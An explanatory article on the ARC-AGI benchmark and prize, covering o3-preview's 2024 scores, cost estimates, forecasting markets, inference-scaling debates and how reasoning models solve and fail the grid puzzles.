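The grand prize also came with conditions that had little to do with the puzzles. An entry had to run without internet access on a single Nvidia P100, an older graphics chip, and finish within 12 hours, or about seven minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize had already doubled the computing allowance because the 2023 winner had used up the old one. Winners also had to publish their code. Models that run only on a company's servers could appear on a separate leaderboard with no prize money.

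Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, drew more forecasters than Metaculus. Its question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024) was about the score of that year's first-prize winner, and 45 people made 370 forecasts on it between June and November. Their final forecast gave a 94% chance to a score from 55% up to 70%, and a 2% chance to a score from 40% up to 55%, the range that included the winner's 53.5%.

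The crowd apparently based its estimate on the top of the leaderboard, where MindsAI had 55.5%. The estimate was right about the best score in the contest but missed the winning score, because MindsAI could not win without publishing its code. The crowd also gave a 1% chance to a score of 85% or higher, which was sensible for a contest that OpenAI's models could not enter.

A much larger group bet on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, which had 202 traders and a price of 49% on 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement. The market would resolve YES only if someone scored at least 85% on the private set, and its author promised to keep that threshold even if ARC Prize changed its own. When the best score was around 30%, one trader asked another to justify betting on 85%. The answer was "Vibes based for the most part", followed by three reasons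 that did not draw on the score history: the puzzles looked easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and beating the benchmark carried status.

The 87.5% result did not settle this market. ARC Prize had tested o3-preview on the semi-private set, through OpenAI's servers, and the contest excluded closed models, as one trader had pointed out. The chance of a YES then fell even as AI systems improved, and Manifold listed it at 20% in June 2025. The chance probably fell because the contest had moved to ARC-AGI-2, which left entrants little reason to keep working on the old private puzzles.

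Greenblatt had set up another market, Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, to allow for closed models. It accepted any model a developer could reach over the internet, within a running cost of roughly $10,000. He wrote in the rules that he did not know how to apply the limit to private models with no public price. He also reserved the right to exclude systems that did much worse on the semi-private set, since that would suggest overfitting to the public puzzles.

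The option for 1 January 2025 narrowly resolved NO. Traders treated the cheaper o3 setting as the one that met the cost limit, and it solved 82.8% of the 400 public puzzles, about nine short of the 340 it needed. The expensive setting easily passed 340 but cost far too much. One trader, who had bought before reading the cost rule, reported losing play money. About six months after the announcement, the option for reaching 85% by the start of 2026 was priced at 91%.

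So the same test results ended the first Metaculus question, but neither of these Manifold bets paid out. A near-duplicate Metaculus question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, stayed open. When six people had forecast on it, the median date was February 2026. By 3 January 2025, two weeks after the o3 announcement, 11 people had forecast and the median had moved to July 2025. Anyone who forecast in those two weeks presumably knew about o3 and thought that 87.5% at that cost, or on that set of puzzles, did not count. Others may not have updated an older forecast.

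ARC Prize misread what its contest measured. Knoop had argued in June that the longer the prize went unclaimed, the stronger the case that progress had stalled and that solving ARC would take new ideas. After three months without a winner, ARC Prize (2024) raised the grand prize from $500,000 to $600,000 and wrote that it was now more confident that existing approaches were insufficient. It reasoned that a large prize leads people to try the easy ideas quickly. It also cited the benchmark's resistance to new reasoning models, then just o1, as evidence for Chollet's definition of intelligence. The same update reported that the best score had risen 12 points in those three months, to 46%.

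By early December, ARC Prize had changed its view and described progress as "no longer stalled". It considered o1 the biggest gain in generalisation by a commercial model since 2019. But no one had beaten the benchmark in five months of a million-dollar contest, and ARC Prize still called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

That conclusion holds only if everyone with a solution was able and willing to enter. A company whose model ran on its own servers could not enter, and MindsAI had just given up a first prize to keep its code private. In the same announcement, ARC Prize said that several large corporate labs had told it about internal efforts to solve the benchmark. OpenAI showed o3-preview's results about two weeks later, so the model must already have existed in some form. The day after the competition's launch, ARC Prize had promised that if somebody beat the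 benchmark privately, the prize would stay open until someone reproduced the result in public.

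## What did o3 score in December 2024, and what did it cost?

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, in the last livestream of its "12 Days of OpenAI" series. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its senior vice president of research, Mark Chen, presented the ARC-AGI scores with ARC Prize, which had run the tests. OpenAI chose the settings. According to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, OpenAI told the testers to set the number of samples per puzzle as well as the usual setting for how long a model reasons. The testers ran each puzzle set once with 6 samples per puzzle and once with 1,024.

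| Puzzle set | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Time per puzzle | Total cost | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 min | $2,680 | $26 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 min | $456,000 | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given | $66,772 | $167 |
| Public evaluation (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given | $760,000 | $1,900 |

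These figures come from the current version of ARC Prize's announcement. The costs are estimates that ARC Prize has revised twice, and one of them looks wrong. Confusingly, ARC Prize calls the 6-sample setting "high-efficiency" and the 1,024-sample setting "low-efficiency", while many other accounts call them "o3 low" and "o3 high", after the amount of computation.

On the semi-private set, o3's attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings (total tokens divided by the number of samples), so the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones. At its high setting, o1 wrote about 22,000 tokens per puzzle in total. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) put one o3 attempt at about 137 pages. He calculated that 1,024 attempts came to some 43 million words per puzzle, about the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, for puzzles his ten-year-old child could solve in about four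 minutes.

The figures for the public set are less consistent. With 171 times as many samples of the same length, the larger run should have used about 19 billion tokens, but ARC Prize lists 9.5 billion. Either the attempts in that run were about half as long, or one of the counts is wrong. The semi-private results are therefore a better guide to how much the extra computation improved the score.

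### The $10,000 limit and the grand prize

The public leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. At the prices ARC Prize first used, the 6-sample run cost about $2,000 on the semi-private puzzles and $6,677 on the public ones, so it qualified and took first place. The 1,024-sample run cost too much to qualify. By the first estimates it cost about $3,460 per puzzle, so three puzzles alone would have exceeded the limit.

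Neither run could win the grand prize, because the contest used only the private set and its rules excluded closed models. ARC Prize said it would keep the contest going until somebody built an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%.

ARC Prize also published the model's attempts from the 1,024-sample run and asked outsiders to study the failures. The model failed about 34 of the 400 public puzzles at that setting, and ARC Prize described them as straightforward for people.

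### How precise are scores on 100 puzzles?

Any score on 100 puzzles depends partly on chance. If a system would solve a share *p* of all puzzles of this kind, its score on a random selection of *n* puzzles typically differs from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. On 100 puzzles, that is 4.3 percentage points for a score of 75.7% and 3.3 points for 87.5%.

A range of two standard errors on either side of a score covers the true rate about 95% of the time. By that measure, o3-preview's true rate was between about 67% and 84% with 6 samples and between about 81% and 94% with 1,024. The 87.5% score is therefore not enough to conclude that the system would beat the 85% threshold on a fresh set of puzzles. A system with a true rate of 85% would score 87.5% or more about a quarter of the time.

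The jump from earlier systems is too large to be explained by chance. The cheaper o3-preview setting scored about 41 points above o1's best result, with a standard error of 6.4 points, and 22 points above Berman's purpose-built system, with a standard error of 6.6. The gap between o3-preview's two settings is less certain, at 11.8 points with a standard error of up to 5.4, though the real uncertainty is probably smaller because both runs used the same puzzles. On the 400 public puzzles, the gap between the two settings was 8.7 points, with a standard error of at most 2.3.

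These calculations account only for chance in the choice of puzzles, not for anything that would shift every score in the same direction, such as OpenAI having trained the model on some of the public ARC puzzles.

Only the public set allows a direct comparison with ordinary people. The 6-sample run scored 22.6 points above the crowd workers' two-attempt average on the same puzzles. Chollet and colleagues wrote that the semi-private results had passed the nominal human baseline for the first time.

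### Why the cost estimate changed

OpenAI did not disclose what the runs cost it. o3-preview was not for sale, so ARC Prize estimated the cost using another model's price. It later revised the estimate twice, changing only the price it used and not the token counts.

| Date | Price assumed per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | about $20 | about $3,460 |
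| March 2025 | about $600 (o1-pro) | about $200 | $20,000 to $34,400 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26.80 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize originally put the cost of the 6-sample run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677, which works out to $60 per million tokens, about what OpenAI charged for o1. It gave no dollar figure for the 1,024-sample run, saying only that it had used roughly 172 times as much computation. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison multiplied the two numbers and got about $1.15 million for the public set. ARC Prize later listed the token count, which implied half that cost at $60 per million tokens.

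The same multiplication gives about $346,000 for the semi-private set. Pfister and Jud (2025) cite this figure in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, and the $3,460 per puzzle comes from it.

In March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. Ord explained that the testers had noticed their estimate for o3 was only a tenth of what OpenAI was charging for o1-pro, a weaker model. The estimate for the 6-sample run rose to about $200 per puzzle. Ord reasoned that the larger run had "presumably" gone from $3,000 to $30,000, and the press picked up his number, as in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task according to estimates*. Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2 instead gives $20,000, only 100 times the cost of the smaller run. The larger run used 172 times as much compute,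 so at $200 for the smaller run it would cost $34,400.

In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to OpenAI's o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens. This lowered the estimates to $26.80 and $4,560. The paper by Chollet and colleagues, dated January 2026, still uses the higher estimates.

One row of the announcement's table does not seem to reflect this last change. The public 6-sample run is still listed at $66,772, which is ten times the original $6,677 and about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, it would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle. The listed figure makes a public puzzle six times as expensive as a semi-private one, even though the model wrote fewer tokens on it. It also makes the 1,024-sample public run look only 11 times as expensive as the 6-sample run.

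The changes affected whether the entry met the leaderboard's $10,000 cost limit. At o1-pro prices, the 6-sample run cost about $20,000 on the semi-private set alone, twice the limit. ARC Prize kept it on the leaderboard, and its June 2025 comparison of models still gave the cost as $200 per puzzle. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025) reported that the entry was labeled "preview" because OpenAI had not yet announced a price. Ord described the limit as $10,000 per puzzle, but the rule refers to the total cost of running the system, and the 1,024-sample run had exceeded that limit from the start.

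None of the three prices is clearly right. A retail price may include a profit or be set at a loss, and the price of o3-pro dates from months after the test, when the same computation may have been cheaper to provide. Ord similarly warned that the price of the o3 version OpenAI released in April 2025 was not necessarily a good guide to what the preview had cost four months earlier. The token counts are more reliable than any of the dollar figures for comparing o3-preview with other systems.

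### What the extra computation bought

Going from 6 samples to 1,024 raised the semi-private score by 11.8 points. That is 171 times as many samples, or about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added about 1.6 points on average. Each doubling also removed about 9% of the remaining failures, which is a fairer measure near the top of the scale, where a system has fewer points left to gain. On the public set, each doubling added about 1.2 points.

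At the December 2025 price, the larger semi-private run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle.

A straight line between the two points gives a rough estimate of scores at other sample counts, though two points can't establish the shape of the curve. On that line, the system would reach 85% with about 350 samples, at about $1,500 per puzzle. Spending the whole $10,000 limit on the semi-private set would have paid for about 30 samples per puzzle at the original price, enough for about 79%. Extending the line down to a single sample gives 71% or 72%. Nobody published a single-sample score, and the real one could be lower if combining even a few samples helps a lot. Still, the cheap setting already gave o3-preview most of the lead over o1 that it had in the run that got the headlines.

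At its cheaper setting, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, 15 times as many as o1 at its high setting. How much of the 41-point gain came from those extra tokens depends on how far o1 would have improved with the same number. Between its low and high settings, o1 gained 14.5 points from roughly three times as many tokens. If each further tripling added as much, o1 would have scored about 70% with 335,000 tokens. It would probably have fallen short of that, since scores level off at some point.

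The extension is also very sensitive to noise in the o1 scores. On the chart available when o3 appeared, regular o1's scores ranged only from 25% to 32%. Extending those scores using the same token counts gives about 49%. So o3-preview either beat what o1 would have done by a wide margin or did only slightly better, and three o1 scores with errors of about five points each are too few and too noisy to tell which.

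### The argument that computation discounts the score

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), which Ord published a month after the announcement, makes the most detailed case for caution. ARC Prize had plotted the scores against cost on an axis where each step multiplies the cost by ten. A straight rising line on such a chart means that each further gain costs several times more than the last, even though it looks like healthy progress.

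Costs that grow this way are typical of brute force, in which a system repeats a basic approach many times to make it more likely that one attempt succeeds. Ord cited a 2024 study, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Their results also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80% when plotted this way, so the shape of a curve cannot show whether a model is doing better than brute force. Ord did not claim that o1 and o3 were only brute force. He guessed that o1 did better because OpenAI had taken so long to develop it, but he thought the published data gave little evidence either way.

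His main complaint was that ARC Prize's chart never compared o1 and o3 at the same cost per puzzle. By his reading, the 6-sample setting used more than 10 times as much computation as o1's low setting, and the 1,024-sample setting more than 1,000 times as much. The resulting system cost about $3,000 to run on a task that an untrained person would do for $3. He wanted companies to plot each model over a range of costs that overlaps with its predecessor's, alongside lines for brute force and for people. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, would be evidence of substantial progress.

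In January, Ord thought o3 was probably on a better trend than o1. He changed his mind in April because the repriced chart showed o3 "barely above" o1's trend, and training on ARC puzzles could easily account for the remaining gap. His April judgement depended on the o1-pro price. The December 2025 revision lowered the cost given for the 6-sample run from $200 to $26.80 per puzzle, which put it back near its January position, although the number of tokens it used had not changed.

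Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI released early in 2025. He estimated that it used 1,000 times less computation and thought it did break the trend. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 34.5% on the semi-private set at its high setting, about the same as the full o1.

Pfister and Jud, of the Lab42 research institute in Switzerland, objected to the method itself. They observed that a solver can build every ARC rule from a small stock of operations and check each combination against the examples. They argued that o3 had reached its score through this "massive trialling", using a great deal of computing power. They concluded that o3's method could not be a basis for AGI, because in the physical world and in most human affairs a system can't test its answers in advance or rely on a ready-made stock of operations.

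Their description of the puzzles is accurate and fits the 2020 winner's program exactly, but it is less clear that it fits o3. OpenAI had not disclosed how the system worked, and a computer can't run reasoning in ordinary language against the examples. Six attempts per puzzle is also very few for a method that depends on trying huge numbers of combinations, although a chain of 56,000 tokens has room for many trials. Their argument about AGI doesn't depend on the price, and would apply equally to a system that tried millions of combinations for a cent.

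ARC Prize had already addressed the charge of brute force on the day of the announcement, when Chollet wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Nobody had tested GPT-4 with that much computation, but Greenblatt's experiments with the closely related GPT-4o allow a rough check. On the curve behind ARC Prize's estimate of 100 million programs for a score of 85%, matching o3-preview's 75.7% would take about 9 million programs per puzzle. Even at only 100 tokens per program, that would be 900 million tokens per puzzle, compared with o3-preview's 335,000.

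The comparison favours Chollet, though it assumes that Greenblatt's method, which had improved quickly, would not have improved further. It also shows that "couldn't" is too strong, because by ARC Prize's own extrapolation a GPT-4-generation model could have reached the score with an absurd amount of computation.

Chollet accepted that the cost was a problem. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, and a person uses only a few cents' worth of energy on one. The 6-sample setting cost about five times the $5 payment at the December 2025 price, and the 1,024-sample setting about 900 times. The announcement required all reported results to include cost. In June 2025, ARC Prize went further, saying that developers can "buy" extra accuracy and that scores without costs are "marketing, not science". By then OpenAI was selling a different version of o3, which scored 60.8% at $0.50 per puzzle.

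### What happened to the price

ARC Prize had expected costs to improve dramatically "over the next few months and years" and told readers to plan for systems that would soon compete with human work. Ord thought it would take longer. He used estimates from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the computation needed by about a factor of 3 each year and that computation got about 1.4 times cheaper, which together lower the cost of a given result about fourfold per year. Closing a thousandfold gap at that rate takes about five years, so he described the 87.5% as a glimpse of what people could afford in 2030. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88% at a human-level cost in less than six years.

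It took a little over one year. The table shows later ARC-AGI-1 results, with o3-preview at the December 2025 price.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26.80 |
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
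| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| By Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| By Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

In the November 2025 figures, from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), the two Google models almost exactly matched o3-preview's two scores. The cheaper one cost about 54 times less than the 6-sample run, and the more expensive one about 100 times less than the 1,024-sample run, although the second comparison relies on a cost presumed from another model's price. Vahdati and colleagues give the GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 results. The last row comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

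Claude Opus 4.6 was the first system in the table to score above 88% for less than Ord's $3 figure for the human price. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* described GPT-5.6 as scoring over 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle. The same month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 97.5% for Anthropic's model but gave no cost.

Ord was right that people could not get the December score at a reasonable price when OpenAI announced it. He was wrong about how long that would last, probably because the fourfold yearly rate he used came from the history of training models. He had warned that this rate might not hold for the cost of running them.

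The slow returns that he criticised also help explain why the price fell so fast. If each doubling of computation adds only 1.6 points, a new model that scores 12 points higher with 6 samples matches what the old model scored with 1,024. A fairly modest improvement in the model therefore cuts the computation needed for the same score 171-fold. The fourfold rate does not account for such savings, which are largest where extra computation raises the score least.

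Vahdati and colleagues put the fall in cost per puzzle from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro at 390-fold. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a newsletter article on the newer model, uses nearly the same starting price, $4,500 per puzzle. The fall is about 300-fold with the original o3-preview estimate of $3,460, and about 3,000-fold at o1-pro prices.

Vahdati and colleagues attribute the saving largely to running fewer samples in parallel, not to more efficient reasoning. Fewer samples do account for most of it, but cutting o3-preview from 1,024 samples to 6 also lowered its score to 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than half the cost of that 6-sample run. Cutting the cost without lowering the score required a better model, or one whose developers had prepared it more thoroughly for this kind of puzzle.

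## How does a reasoning model such as o3 solve the puzzles?

For each puzzle, o3-preview read the grids as text, wrote a very long chain of thought and finished with an answer grid. It did this 6 or 1,024 times per puzzle, depending on the setting, and OpenAI's system then reduced the answers to a final one. OpenAI has published little beyond this outline, so most of the detail comes from token counts, remarks by OpenAI's researchers, and tests of similar models whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside them) anyone can download.

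### From grid to answer

Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that the prompt was very simple. A person sees the test grid of the falling-cells puzzle like this:

```
6 0 0
6 0 7
0 0 0
```

A language model reads the grid as one long line, 6 0 0 6 0 7 0 0 0, with separators between the digits. The two 6s touch in the picture but are three digits apart in the text. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are about 60 tokens apart. A full 30 by 30 answer takes about 1,800 tokens.

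The model writes a chain of thought before answering. In it, the model might reject a flip, propose that cells fall, check that rule against both examples, and consider what happens when two cells share a column. Unlike a program search, the model has to write out what each rule would produce and compare that with the example, so it can make mistakes in the check. OpenAI hides the chains of its o-series models from users, and nobody outside the company knows how closely o3-preview's resembled this sketch.

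The token counts do show how long the chains were. The average of about 56,000 tokens per sample comes from dividing each semi-private run's total by its puzzles and samples:

33,500,000 ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 for the cheaper run

5,700,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 for the larger run

Since even the biggest answer grid takes about 1,800 tokens, nearly all of the text was reasoning.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated o3's token use from its price in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). At $60 per million tokens, about $5,000 per puzzle implied some 80 million tokens per answer, far more than any model could write in one chain. He thought this was why people had begun to speculate about unusual search methods. Dividing the total by 1,024 samples gave him an estimate of 78,000 tokens per sample, and the published counts later lowered it to about 55,000.

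### What voting adds

Mitchell and Lambert both understood the samples as independent queries with the same prompt, after which the system returns the most common answer. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI's charts for o1 had already included results from a majority vote over 64 samples, which OpenAI mentioned only in a caption. ARC Prize did not explain in its announcement how o3-preview's samples were combined, so the majority vote is an inference, though a likely one.

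As in MindsAI's system, voting relies on right grids repeating while wrong ones vary. Suppose a model gets a certain puzzle right in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers never repeat. With six samples, the right grid wins whenever it turns up at least twice. The chance of that is

1 − 0.6⁶ − 6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If the system breaks ties at random, it will sometimes also succeed when the right grid turns up only once, which raises its success rate to 80%. Each attempt still has only a 40% chance of being right.

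The gain depends on the wrong answers differing from each other. If the model misreads the puzzle the same way every time it fails, the wrong grid gets 60% of the votes and usually wins. The table gives the chance of a correct final answer when the wrong answers are all different and when they are all the same, with ties broken at random.

| Right answers per sample | 6 samples, wrong grids all differ | 6 samples, wrong grids all match | 1,024 samples, wrong grids all differ | 1,024 samples, wrong grids all match |
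|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 1% | about 100% | about 0% |
| 30% | 63% | 16% | about 100% | about 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 32% | about 100% | about 0% |
| 50% | 91% | 50% | about 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 97% | 68% | about 100% | about 100% |

With 1,024 samples, chance hardly matters any more. The system solves a puzzle if the right grid is the model's most common answer to it, and fails otherwise. On this reading, o3-preview's 87.5% means that on roughly an eighth of the puzzles some wrong grid was more common than the right one, or the right one never appeared. Another thousand samples would have changed little on those puzzles. (If the system used both permitted answers to submit its two most common grids, the right one only had to come second.)

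This also explains why the small run did so well. Extending a straight line through the two results gives an estimated score of 71% or 72% for a single sample. If the model had solved every puzzle 72% of the time, a vote among just six samples would have raised the score to nearly 100%. The actual gain was small, so the model must have solved most puzzles almost every time and a few almost never. Voting made a difference only to the puzzles in between.

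### Why accuracy followed the logarithm of computation

Before o3, OpenAI's chart of o1 on a mathematics contest and Greenblatt's experiments with GPT-4o had both shown scores rising by the same amount each time computation doubled. People call this relationship log-linear because the score is roughly *a* + *b* log₂(computation).

Such a line can appear when puzzles vary enormously in difficulty. If a model solves a puzzle once in 100 attempts on average, it needs a few hundred attempts to be nearly sure of solving it at least once. For a puzzle it solves once in 1,000 attempts, it needs a few thousand. If each tenfold step in difficulty contains about as many puzzles as the last, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved puzzles.

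The argument assumes that the system can recognise a right answer when it finds one. ARC Prize wrote in September 2024 that accuracy would keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as the search had an external verifier. Greenblatt's method had an imperfect verifier, because it could run each program on the demonstrations. Voting among samples has no verifier. If a model finds the right grid once in 200 attempts, 1,024 samples will contain about five copies of it, and any wrong grid that appears six times will beat it. Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025) write in *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* that voting "often saturates" with enough samples. A log-linear trend measured with a verifier is therefore a poor guide to how much o3-preview could have improved with more samples.

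### How reinforcement learning shapes the chains

OpenAI has not published its training algorithm for the o-series, but the general method is known. Drori and colleagues write a reasoning model as a function that gives a probability to each chain of thought *z* and answer *y* for a problem *x*:

*p*(*z*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*z* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes that chain, and the second is the probability that it then gives that answer. For problems with checkable answers, a computer assigns a reward *R*, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the model's weights to maximize the average reward. In the simplest version, each change raises the probability of a chain and its answer in proportion to the reward they earned.

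Say a model writes eight chains for one mathematics problem and two of them reach the right answer. Training makes those two, and chains resembling them, a little more likely. If both rechecked an intermediate result, the model will recheck slightly more often in future, though nobody instructed it to. Training also rewards chains that were right by luck, but over a very large number of problems it rewards useful habits more often.

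OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested early versions of o3 on programming contests. When o3 could not easily tell whether a fast program was correct, it often wrote a slow, simple one as well and compared their outputs. Engineers had hand-designed a strategy for using computation at test time for an earlier system, o1-ioi, which had a rating of 2214 (98th percentile) on the contest site Codeforces. The o3 versions reached 2724 (99.8th percentile) without a hand-designed strategy.

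OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed o3's advantage over o1 mainly to more reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. A graph from an OpenAI livestream gives an idea of how much more. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* interprets it as showing that o3 used ten times as much training computation as o1, although the presenters did not explain the details.

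None of this shows which problems OpenAI trained on, though the company said it had used some of the public ARC puzzles. It is also unclear how OpenAI chose which chains to reward. ARC Prize guessed in September 2024 that OpenAI used automatic checks for mathematics and code, and had people label chains for less formal tasks.

### Did o3 search?

Chollet guessed that o3 went beyond voting and reinforcement learning by searching through possible chains of thought. In the December announcement, ARC Prize compared the method to AlphaZero's tree search and presumed that an evaluator model guided the search. In such a search, the system writes several possible next steps, scores each unfinished chain, continues the promising ones and backtracks when a chain looks bad. With independent sampling, the system completes every chain separately and compares only the final grids.

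Chollet's main argument that o3 uses search was the volume of text. He wrote that a puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths. But 1,024 independent attempts of ordinary length would also add up to that many tokens.

McAleese said the o-series models were still "just" language models with reinforcement learning added. Because o3 arrived about three months after o1, Lambert thought the simplest explanation was that it used the same design and training method on a larger scale. He found only hearsay in favour of tree search, and admitted he had mistakenly supported the idea in his first article on o1.

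The token counts don't rule out a search inside each sample, and the run time is a small hint of one. ARC Prize gave 1.3 minutes per puzzle for the cheaper run. A single chain of 56,000 tokens would need about 700 tokens per second to finish in that time, several times faster than commercial models usually wrote. The system might have generated parts of a chain in parallel, but it might also have run on unusually fast hardware, or the 1.3 minutes might be an average over puzzles that ran side by side.

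Part of the dispute is over what counts as search. A model that proposes a rule, rejects it and tries another in its chain of thought is already searching, in the ordinary sense. Mitchell at first called o3's approach brute force, then decided that "heuristic search" was closer, because a trained network steers what it tries. The rest of the dispute is over whether a second model scored unfinished chains while o3-preview was answering. Mitchell did not know who was right.

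OpenAI's programming paper is the best evidence on this point, because it says the company relied on reinforcement learning alone, without hand-designed test-time strategies. The paper covers early versions of o3 on a different kind of task, so it doesn't settle the question for ARC. But Lambert's explanation needs fewer assumptions and fits the published numbers. OpenAI has not said which base model it started from, how much reinforcement learning it did, or how it combined the samples. Four months after the announcement, ARC Prize still called its own ideas about o3's design speculative in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

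### What open models show

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, with their weights and a description of the training. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1 also had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example chains of thought. ARC Prize tested both models on the semi-private puzzles without adding a search procedure.

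| System | Supervised fine-tuning on chains | Average tokens per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | No | 11,000 | 14% |
| R1 | Yes | 6,000 | 15.8% |
| o1, low setting | Presumed | 7,000 | 20.5% |

GPT-4o, the best-known language model without reasoning training, had scored 5% on the same set. The two DeepSeek models, which are plain language models with that training, scored about three times as high without using search. The R1-Zero result also weakens Chollet's claim in December that such systems depend on chains written or labelled by human experts. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is smaller than the standard error on 100 puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that human examples are unnecessary where a computer can check the answers, but still thought them necessary for reasoning across a wider range of subjects. DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero's chains were hard to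 read and mixed languages, but ARC Prize saw almost none of this on the puzzles.

These results alone can't explain the 75.7% score. ARC Prize accounted for the gap by listing o3-preview's method as "search + sampling", based on its earlier guess. By April 2025, ARC Prize estimated that a single chain of thought usually scores at most about 30%. It had just measured the released o3 at 53% on its medium setting, counting seven unanswered puzzles as wrong, and did not think larger base models or ordinary chains of thought could easily explain that result.

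Later open models scored well above 30% on similar puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues built a generator for ARC-style puzzles and produced 1,600 new ones around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B got 45.4%. The researchers ran the models themselves and averaged three runs without pooling the answers, so there was no hidden search or voting. These puzzles are simpler than many in ARC-AGI-1, and the scores are not comparable with o3's. But the results show that a language model can solve many such puzzles by writing one chain of thought, so tree search is less necessary to explain o3's 2024 score.

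### The puzzles o3 could not solve

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar (anokas) studied the 34 public puzzles that o3-preview failed. He found that some of the failures seemed to involve the text format. In several, the model clearly had the right idea but wrote a grid of the wrong size or skipped a row.

He then sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and poorly on those with more than 512 cells. For o3 the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size gains a large part of the benchmark at once. The success of the crowd workers in LeGris and colleagues' study did not depend on grid size. o3-preview did better than the average worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest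 ones.

Larger grids might simply need harder reasoning, so Bober-Irizar tested the same rules at two sizes. He took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on the first try and doubled every row and column, which makes each grid four times as large and leaves the rule essentially unchanged. o1-mini solved 8 of the enlarged versions (21%). Some drop was likely anyway, because the model's answers vary from run to run. But when he retested 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had recorded as solved, o1-mini solved 39 of them again (68%). He had no access to o3, so he couldn't measure how much of the effect remained in the newer model.

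All-or-nothing marking makes the size effect steeper. A model that has the right rule but writes each cell wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, would get a 10 by 10 grid completely right 37% of the time and a 30 by 30 grid almost never. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would get them right 90% and 41% of the time. At 0.01%, it would get the large grid right 91% of the time. Steady improvement in copying digits would then look like a sudden ability to solve large puzzles.

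Voting corrects such slips when they fall in different places in different samples, but if nearly every sample contains one, no grid repeats. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC probably understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated the jump to o3. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also argues that such benchmarks have a perception bottleneck. But perception can't be the whole explanation, because o1-preview used the same text format as GPT-4o and scored more than three times as high on the semi-private set. The longer settings of o1 scored higher still.

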